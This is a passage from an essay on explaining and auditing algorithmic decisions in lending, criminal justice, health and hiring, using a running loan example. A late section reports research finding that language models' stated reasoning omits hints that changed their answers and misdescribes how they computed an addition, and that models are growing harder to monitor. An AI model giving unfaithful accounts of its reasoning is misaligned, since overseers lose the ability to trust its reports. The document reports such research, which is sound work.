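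For the same decision, an explainable model can be nearly as accurate or much less accurate, depending on what data the institution uses. A lender that uses three columns of numbers loses little accuracy by using a readable formula. A lender that has a language model read two years of bank statements might lose a lot by switching to one. It could sometimes have the language model count late rent payments and then use that count in a formula, so that Ana could check the count against her own statements. This works only if the lender can say in advance which facts it wants from the text.

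### What readable models cost

Rudin admits that good interpretable models take more work. Finding the best short list of rules requires searching an enormous number of possible lists. Her colleagues' program did this for the Broward County data in under a minute, but larger problems remain difficult. Billa and colleagues also found that training takes significantly longer with methods designed to keep models small. Building interpretable models also requires people who know the subject, and many organisations do not employ them.

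Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This argument is convincing for a large bank or a national benefits office, which can spread the cost of that time over millions of decisions. It is less convincing for a small lender, which will probably buy its model from a vendor. The vendor has little reason to offer a readable model, because few customers would pay to license three rules they could copy.

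Small losses of accuracy also matter when a model is used for many decisions. Suppose a readable model is wrong in 14.2% of cases and an opaque one in 14.0%. A lender with 5,000 applications a year would make 10 more mistakes with the readable model. A credit bureau whose scores determine the outcome of 50 million applications would cause 100,000 more, each either refusing someone who would have repaid or lending to someone who could not. If the bureau finds the same gap year after year, it cannot call the loss negligible, but a gap seen once in a test may be smaller than the errors from mistyped data or changes in who applies.

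### Where the trade-off is real

The evidence suggests that a good additive model loses very little accuracy in credit decisions based on ordinary financial records. The same probably holds for predicting reoffending from age and criminal record. It may also hold for bail in New York, but in their main results Kleinberg and his colleagues compared boosted trees with judges. Someone would have to test a readable model on the same cases to find out how much of the reduction in jailing it would preserve.

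In medicine, whether an explainable model is less accurate depends on the data. A risk score based on age, blood pressure and a few test results may lose almost no accuracy by being explainable, while a system that interprets scans or doctors' notes would lose a great deal. The same difference exists in hiring between models that use application forms and those that use recorded interviews.

The stricter of Rudin's two proposed rules for high-stakes decisions would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Taken literally, this rule would let a company keep an opaque credit model that scores 0.867 because the interpretable alternative scores 0.865. A regulator would therefore have to decide how small a difference to ignore.

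The milder rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The hospital would then know whether it was really choosing between 300 errors and 500. But a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to build a good interpretable one, and since no interpretable method is best for every task, it could easily report the results of a poor one. A regulator could guard against this by letting independent researchers try to build a better interpretable model from the same data.

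## Whether explanations are true to the model and help people challenge decisions

Three methods of producing after-the-fact explanations are widely used. The original formula used by Ana's lender is a good test of them, because anyone can check the explanations against it. The formula is 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − 15 × missed payments + 10 × postcode band, and the lender approves applicants who score 60 or more. Ana earns 30,000 euros, has missed one payment and lives in band 0, so she scores 45.

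### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues propose telling people what would have changed the result, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A program starts from the person's data, x, and looks for an altered version, x′, that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score and d measures how far the altered person is from the real one. The program raises λ, the weight on reaching the target score, until the altered person's score is close enough to the target. This doesn't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings.

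Three single changes would each get Ana the loan. Which of them is "closest" to her depends on how the lender compares euros with payments and postcodes. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of people's values from the median. Suppose it is 1 for both missed payments and postcode bands.

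| Change that gets Ana the loan | Distance if the MAD of income is 10,000 euros | Distance if it is 5,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 euros more income | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| No missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Address in band 2 | 2 | 2 |

If a lender gave Ana only the closest counterfactual, it would tell her to earn more if its applicants had very different incomes, and mention the missed payment if they earned similar amounts. It wouldn't mention her address in either case. Explanations based on her income, the missed payment or her address would all be true, so the lender decides what she learns when it chooses a measure of distance. This matters in law too, because the Court of Justice has suggested that a counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation. Wachter and colleagues think that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the closest one.

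One test of counterfactual explanations used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, the program looked for changes to these details that would have produced an average prediction. For both Black students, they included a change of race to white. With a cruder measure of how far the changed details were from the real ones, the program proposed a meaningless grade average of −1.6 for one student.

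A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no influence, because changing race might also have altered the prediction.

### Local approximation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016. To explain Ana's refusal, it would

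1. invent a large number of people similar to Ana by varying her data,
2. run the lender's model on each of them, and
3. find the formula g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … that best matches the model's scores for these people.

The weights in this formula are the explanation. The average of (g(x) − f(x))² over the invented people measures how closely the formula matches the model near Ana.

Since the lender's formula has this form, LIME would recover its weights of 2, −15 and 10. Now suppose the lender uses a model that stops adding points for income above 31,000 euros. If the invented incomes are spread evenly between 29,000 and 31,000 euros, LIME gives a weight of 2 points for every extra thousand, and if they are spread evenly between 20,000 and 40,000, it gives about 1.15. Ana could not learn from either number that a rise above 31,000 euros would earn her no more points, and she might spend a year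 working towards one.

LIME also generates its made-up people at random, so two runs can produce different weights for the same applicant. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives LIME the lowest mark for stability, 1 out of 5, and gives the next method, SHAP, a 4. These marks are a rough guide at best, because they are the researchers' judgements of the literature, drafted with ChatGPT and then revised.

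### Shapley values

SHAP, published in 2017, is a form of feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The share of input j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the others have the values of people in a comparison group. In other words, the method switches the inputs one at a time from the group's values to Ana's, notes how far the score moves when j switches, and averages this over every possible order.

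In a formula that only adds, the order doesn't matter, and each share is the weight times the difference between Ana's value and the group's average. The next table uses new invented averages.

| Input | Ana | Average of all applicants | Points Ana loses by comparison | Average in band 0 | Points Ana loses by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 35 | 10 | 32 | 4 |
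| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Postcode band | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 45 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 55 | 10 |

Ana loses as much for her address as for her income when she is compared with all applicants, but nothing for her address when she is compared with people in the same address band. The second comparison removes the proxy from the explanation, although the formula is the same and both breakdowns add up correctly. American reason codes depend on a comparison group in much the same way.

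In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show this effect with an artificial dataset of two population groups. When they compared a person with her own group instead of with everyone, nearly all the attribution moved from one input to another.

SHAP values are also easy to mistake for advice. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points only from people who have missed a payment and also live in band 0. Ana, who meets both conditions, loses 20 points compared with someone who meets neither, and SHAP attributes 10 of them to each input. But changing either input alone would restore all 20. If Ana read "missed payment: −10" as the amount she would gain from a clean record, she would underestimate the gain by half.

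### Several explanations of one decision

Ana wants grounds for reversing the refusal, and her lender would rather let it stand. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. They contrast it with cooperative contexts, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, where having several explanations of the same result helps. When interests conflict, whoever supplies the explanation can choose the one that suits them.

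Their experiments show how many different explanations there are to choose from. They applied four attribution methods to a boosted-tree model's prediction about one person and got four clearly different results for which inputs mattered. On a German dataset of loan applicants with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. They also fitted two types of model to diabetes data. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both.

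The SHAP explanations for a classifier that diagnosed breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for a classifier of the same kind trained on random diagnoses. This is worrying for anyone who judges an explanation by how sensible it looks.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so nobody can show that one reasonable explanation method is more correct than another. Even so, Ana's three counterfactuals are all true, and so are both divisions of her lost points. They answer different questions, and the lender picks the question. A regulator could limit that freedom by fixing the question in advance, for example by requiring lenders to compare each applicant with all applicants. The lender would still choose the model, which also affects the explanation.

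*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how much SHAP's ranking of the inputs differs between models that make the same prediction. The study used 24 datasets, four tree-based models and a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. It compared the rankings for each pair of models, using only cases where all five models made the same prediction. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

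In the COMPAS data on reoffending, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression both rated some defendants as high risk. SHAP identified previous convictions as the main factor for the boosted trees and age for the logistic regression. In census data on income, the logistic regression's three most important inputs consistently included sex, while those of the boosted trees were marital status, family relationship and occupation. The logistic regression's list would alarm someone checking for sex discrimination, but the boosted trees' list might not.

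The models differed slightly in overall accuracy (79% for the logistic regression and about 82% for the others), and each explanation may describe its own model correctly, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But these results give reason not to read an explanation as a fact about the person. A defendant who hears that his age made him high risk has learned something about the logistic regression, and another model that predicted the same risk with equal confidence would have produced a different explanation.

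Thackshanaramana B suggests measuring how well several models' explanations agree about each person and treating an explanation as unreliable when agreement is low. This warning would be useful to a researcher but less useful to Ana, who is entitled to know what the model that refused her did, regardless of what other models would have done.

### Recourse and contestation

Someone who seeks recourse wants to change her circumstances to get a better decision next time, while someone who contests a decision wants to show that it was wrong so that the institution reverses it. Huang and Grote argue that one counterfactual cannot serve both purposes. Recourse requires inputs that the person can change, while a claim of discrimination usually rests on traits that she cannot. For example, a job applicant cannot act on being told "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger",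 but the statement may be very good evidence of discrimination.

Even for recourse, a person may know what must change without knowing how to change it. Ana might earn 7,500 euros more by moving to another employer. If her lender also gave 5 points for each year in the current job, she would lose 25 points for the five years she has spent in hers. Most methods for finding counterfactuals treat the inputs as independent and would not account for this loss. Ana may also be able to raise her score without becoming more likely to repay, for example by giving her cousin's address, and the lender then has a reason to withhold the advice.

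Challenging a decision is harder still. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected applicant who would still have been denied an interview if only her race or only her gender had been different, but would have got one as a white man. To rule out discrimination, somebody would have to check every combination of traits that should not count, which means 7 combinations for 3 traits and 1,023 for 10.

Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find wrong data. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts incorrectly, telling her that she would have got the mortgage with lower debts may alert her to the error, but only if the bank chooses that counterfactual over others. Showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable.

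### Why an error nearby is not enough

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should lead an institution, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. Suppose Ana's lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which the lender's decision could be open to challenge, from strongest to weakest.

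| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her correct data put her chance above 90%, but the lender refused her | Wrong data, or conflicting results from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about somebody similar to her | A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense |
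| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for somebody similar to her | A LIME weight that points the wrong way |

They illustrate the third level with a decision tree trained on the same German loan data that Bordt and colleagues used. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted him if he had asked for 38 marks more. If two such similar applications deserve the same answer, one of the model's answers is wrong, but that doesn't show that he should win a challenge. Perhaps the lender should have approved 1,344 marks, or perhaps it should also have refused 1,382. In the second case, the refusal was right and the model's mistake was that it would have approved the larger loan.

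LIME gives even weaker evidence. For the same applicant, it showed that asking for a larger loan raised the score. If larger loans are in fact riskier, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere near him, but the error might be too small to change anyone's result. Freiesleben and colleagues prove both points in general and note that most models are wrong somewhere.

The tree in this example was correct for 68% of applicants, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. A lender would be unlikely to use such a model, but the logic does not depend on the model's accuracy.

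Explanations remain more useful under this argument than the paper's title suggests, for two reasons. First, Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to overturn a decision and evidence strong enough to make someone review it. Evidence that a difference of 38 marks would reverse a refusal easily meets the lower standard. Second, Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the lender's values, including objections about discrimination. If the law forbids the lender to count Ana's address, the fact that she would have got the loan in band 2 is a direct objection to her own refusal, not a sign of an error somewhere nearby.

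### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement among equally accurate models. Suppose the lender could have used any of 100 equally accurate models, of which 60 refuse Ana and 40 approve her. If she deserves the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she does not, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

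This figure can never exceed 50%, so by itself it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is better evidence that the result was partly luck, which seems a good reason to have a person review the case, but not to grant the loan automatically. The lender would also have to train many models to produce the figure, and has little incentive to do so.

Ana has a stronger case if the data were wrong. If she can prove that her bank caused the missed payment by mistake, her score rises to 60 and she qualifies under the lender's own formula. The lender could then refuse her only by doubting the model it relies on. To find such an error, she needs to see the data the model used. To know whether the error changed the decision, she needs someone to rerun the model with the correct figure.

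The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts outside the model. A student whose essay is flagged by cheating-detection software may have early drafts and a version history that show she wrote it herself. Ana may have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, taking more facts into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real lenders do not have an ideal model for every document an applicant might send, so an employee has to judge how much the contract matters. Applicants will also tend to send only what helps them. Lenders therefore have reason to weigh such evidence carefully, but one that refuses to look at it is choosing to decide with less information than it could have.

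### Letting applicants question the model

Both groups of researchers would let people test changes of their own choosing. Under Huang and Grote's proposal, an applicant could query the model a limited number of times. Ana might test what would have happened if she had lived in band 2, with everything else unchanged, and learn that she would have got the loan. The lender could no longer hide this from her by choosing a different counterfactual.

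The limit exists because someone who can ask unlimited questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. But it also creates a problem, because applicants have to know what to ask. Kyle Behm, for example, knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have thought to ask whether the personality test had counted against him. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their questions, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. Answering a question costs almost nothing, but case workers have to be paid, so counterfactuals lose much of their appeal as a cheap solution.

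Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this kind of access. The right to give one's view of a decision fits well with presenting evidence from outside the model. The case for a right to question the model is weaker, because the Court of Justice has not clearly said that a company must tell applicants how changes they choose would affect the decision.

### Justification in place of technical explanation

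Lawyers often do not know what to do with the output of LIME or SHAP. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that he and his co-authors found this when they showed such explanations to legal professionals, who are used to facts and arguments rather than text that a program has marked as important. He thinks a list of weights helps developers find faults but gives a refused borrower nothing to argue with.

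Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they justify it afterwards. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a judgment, but she must give reasons for it, even when she relies on an expert's report. She cannot simply say that the expert decided. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard. The bank should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from these to the refusal.

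A justification of this kind would let Ana reply. If the lender argued that one missed payment makes her a bad risk, she could point to the bank's mistake. But a persuasive letter about the missed payment could still leave out the postcode. An appeal court faces the same difficulty with a human judge, though a judge does not apply one hidden rule to thousands of people.

The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a justification that leaves out the postcode should not be enough in the EU. The lender would first have to establish what the model did, which is difficult, and then defend it. Górski seems to accept this when he says that an employee should turn technical results into a form the customer can act on. His proposal is therefore more convincing as an addition to technical explanation than as a substitute for it.

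### Experiments on people

An explanation might help people notice when a system is wrong, or it might only make them more comfortable with the result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula and others could not. Participants who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's answers. But showing people the formula made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information.

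This is also a problem for supporters of interpretable models, because the formula people were shown was the real one, not an after-the-fact estimate. A person who can follow a model may still miss its errors.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, participants who got an explanation followed wrong advice less often than those who got only the answer, but on easy mazes the explanation made no difference. The researchers argue that people check advice when the benefit outweighs the effort, and checking a path drawn through a difficult maze is much quicker than solving the maze.

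If that is right, explanations should help most when they point to something a person can verify. Ana can check "one missed payment in March" against her bank statement in a minute, but she can't check whether a missed payment should lower her score by 15 points.

Explanations can also discourage people from challenging a decision. A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports the results on seven-point scales.

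| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

The explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. The researchers regard this as a way to strengthen trust in courts. That is a benefit when the ruling is sound, but a person with a good case is worse off if an explanation weakens their wish to appeal. The participants only imagined a ruling, so real litigants with money or liberty at stake might behave differently. Still, the result gives institutions a reason to offer explanations other than exposing their mistakes. It also means a regulator should not take a fall in complaints as proof that decisions have improved.

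### The reasons language models give

A language model can decide on an application and write a letter giving reasons within seconds. But the letter is also model output, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the decision.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was different from the procedure they had traced.

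Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

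Both models are now old, but the problem remains in newer ones. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a reader learns less from the reasoning it does write.

Ana's lender could run a test like that of Chen and colleagues on its own system by changing only the address on an application and having the language model decide again. If the decision changes but neither letter mentions the address, the stated reasons are incomplete. This test can show that an explanation is false, but researchers have to look inside the network to find the true one.

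Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard, so an explanation that a bank drew from one could still be wrong.

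## Whether testing outcomes can take the place of explanation

An auditor can count how many minority applicants a lender refuses without knowing why it refused any of them. Several researchers therefore propose looking for discrimination by measuring how a system treats groups, and relying less on explanations. This is one kind of audit, in which someone other than the people who run a system examines its inputs, results or internals. Measuring groups suits this purpose because, as Edwards and Veale point out, discrimination may become visible only when someone looks at all of a system's users together.

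Researchers audited human decisions this way before they audited software. In a study published in 1991, testers bargained for new cars at dealerships, all using the same strategy. The study showed that women and minority testers got worse prices than white men, without having to explain the salesmen's reasoning.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

The simplest demand for transparency is that organisations publish their code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a system is fair. The code of a machine-learning system shows how the program learns, but not the rule it learned. If a lender published the whole training program for its boosted-tree model, Ana would still learn nothing about how the model treats her postcode.

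Even if a lender publishes its rule, applicants cannot tell whether the lender applied it to them. The problem is worse when chance plays a part, as in the US diversity visa lottery. A corrupt official could rerun the draw until a friend won, and the published code would look the same.

Publication can also do harm. If a tax office revealed which tax return entries it treats as signs of fraud, people who cheat would change those entries. Publishing the data behind a credit model could expose the finances of past borrowers.

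Kroll and colleagues propose designing systems that outsiders can check even while parts stay secret. Before any applications arrive, Ana's lender could compute a short string of characters from its formula and publish the string. This string, called a commitment, reveals nothing about the formula, but the lender cannot later switch formulas without being caught. If Ana sued, a court could order the lender to reveal the formula, and an expert could check that it matches the string and gives her 45 points.

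This would stop the lender from singling Ana out or rewriting its policy after she complained, but the lender could still commit to a formula that includes postcodes and apply it to everyone. Kroll and colleagues accept that a rule can be consistent without being good, and they discuss further techniques for building non-discrimination into a system. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so technical tools cannot guarantee its absence. For example, no check of the formula would reveal why most of the minority in Ana's city lives in band 0.

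### Why discrimination may be easier to find in software

Three of the researchers behind the New York bail study later joined the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out that a manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or not know it. An investigator can rerun a program with the applicant's sex changed and compare the results, which is not possible with a manager's decision.

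The program that does the training is separate from the scoring rule it produces. People decide which outcome to predict, which inputs to offer and which past cases to learn from, and the scoring rule then follows more or less mechanically. For instance, a police force that trains a model to find recruits who will make many arrests will get different recruits from a force that looks for people who get on well with residents. An investigator who knows these choices can work out how much of a gap between groups comes from each of them, and how much reflects differences that existed beforehand.

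The choices also leave evidence. The employer that trained its program to find people who are rarely late may claim to value punctuality most, but the claim looks false if years of its performance reviews never mention punctuality. An investigator can also retrain the model on the same data. If the new version is much more accurate, the employer built a poor model, perhaps on purpose.

This testing depends on companies keeping their data and models and letting investigators examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their method also suits models that stay fixed for a while, so it works badly for search engines and online advertising, where the model may change before anyone has stored a copy.

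Even an investigator with every file would miss some bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interview badly. The firm's records then show women doing worse at the job, and a model trained on those records will underrate women. The data do not include the interviews that would explain this.

### An audit of 400 applications

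Suppose an auditor examines a bank that received 200 loan applications from the majority and 200 from a minority. The bank approved 120 of the majority applicants (60%) and 84 of the minority applicants (42%). The ratio of the minority rate to the majority rate is 42/60 = 0.70.

In employment cases, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. According to *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

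The auditor can be fairly sure that the gap is not due to chance. If both groups were equally likely to be approved, a gap of 18 points or more would turn up in only about one in 3,000 such audits. But very different lending practices can produce such a gap, as two hypothetical banks show.

| | Majority applicants approved | Minority applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| North Bank, strong finances | 90 of 100 | 36 of 40 |
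| North Bank, weak finances | 30 of 100 | 48 of 160 |
| South Bank, strong finances | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| South Bank, weak finances | 30 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

Each bank approves 120 majority applicants and 84 minority applicants, a ratio of 0.70. North Bank treats people with similar finances alike, and its gap arises because fewer minority applicants have strong finances. South Bank approves fewer minority applicants at both levels of financial strength. An auditor who saw only the totals could not tell the banks apart.

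The fuller table still does not show whether either bank's practice is justified. South Bank may be using another fact that predicts repayment well, and North Bank may define "strong finances" in a way that counts against the minority and predicts little. As with Ana's postcode band, the justification depends on how much each input improves the prediction.

The audit is least informative about individuals. If South Bank had approved minority applicants at the same rates as majority applicants, 36 of the 116 minority applicants it refused would have got loans, but the figures do not show which 36. If Ana were among the 116, the audit might help her in court, since a statistic of this kind can shift the burden of proof to the other side, but she would not learn from it why South Bank refused her. It also probably wouldn't reveal that her own bank had mistakenly recorded a missed payment, because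 such random errors affect both groups.

A bank can also raise its ratio without improving its rule. Approving any 12 more minority applicants would bring the ratio up to 0.80, even if they were not the ones the rule had treated unfairly.

### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The best-known audit of an algorithmic decision system is a journalistic one from 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only those scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted a "medium" or "high" score as a prediction of reoffending.

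| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe rejected this conclusion, arguing that a given rating meant about the same for both groups, as the last row of the table suggests.

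Both were right about the figures, and no imperfect score could have satisfied both of them. In these data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were rearrested. For any group, the share of harmless people whom a score wrongly flags is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the share of the group who are rearrested, PPV is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and FNR is the share of rearrested people whom the score missed. Suppose a score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both groups. It would still wrongly flag 42% of the harmless Black defendants and 26% of the harmless white ones, simply because p differs. The conflict would disappear only if both groups were rearrested equally often or the score made no mistakes.

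Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and explaining how COMPAS works would not settle that choice. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about being wrongly flagged, while a judge wants a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant.

Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Lum and Isaac's point that police records over-represent the ethnic groups police concentrate on. A score could then match the arrest data equally well for both groups and still overstate one group's risk.

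*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in building its dataset, which put the reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the error changed the predictive values but had little effect on the rates of wrongful flags and missed reoffenders, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

The reporters needed scores linked to named people, their ethnicity and what happened to them afterwards, but they did not need an explanation of any score. They never had the formula. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe told them only the basics of it, such as its use of education and employment. So the audit could show a pattern without showing which of the program's 137 questions produced it.

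### The health program that predicted costs

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors found a gap between Black and white patients in a commercial program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses, and they traced its cause. The program did not use ethnicity as an input. The researchers had the records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital, including their scores, illnesses and costs. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to put them forward automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

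The program predicted what each patient would cost, about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so cost was a poor measure of need, as in the models that Huang and Grote mention. Black patients made up 17.7% of those put forward, and the researchers estimated that removing the gap would raise this to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

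An auditor who compared the program's predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the problem because they knew what the program predicted and had a separate measure of health. They did not have to follow the program's calculations. An explanation for one patient, such as "your medical costs were low last year", would have been true and sounded reasonable.

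This is the kind of case Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind, in which a person chose the wrong outcome and the records show that choice. It also required far more access than a journalist can usually get from a private company, because Florida's open-records law does not cover hospitals' or lenders' files.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has made outcome testing compulsory in hiring. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes its Local Law 144 as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the law, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* summarises it, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if

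- an audit has taken place within the past year,
- information about the audit is public, and
- candidates or employees have received notice.

The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. Auditors must report the ratio from the example above, which the law calls the impact ratio, for groups defined by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. They do not have to examine age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.70 and continuing to use the tool.

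Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and had found 116 by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% use software to handle applications, according to an industry report. Employers have much freedom to decide whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80.

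Higher ratios are hard to trust. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from other companies using the same tool, even if those companies set different cut-offs. When real data are scarce, auditors may use test data. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool.

For tools that score candidates, the law requires a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's, but the published audit will not show this difference.

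Missing data cause further trouble. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Return to the bank that approved 84 of 200 minority applicants and 60% of the majority, and suppose it also had 100 applicants of unknown ethnicity. If all 100 belonged to the minority, its approval rate would lie somewhere between

84/300 = 28% and 184/300 = 61%

depending on how many of them the bank approved. The ratio could then be anything from 0.47 to 1.02. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how much was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They admit that the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

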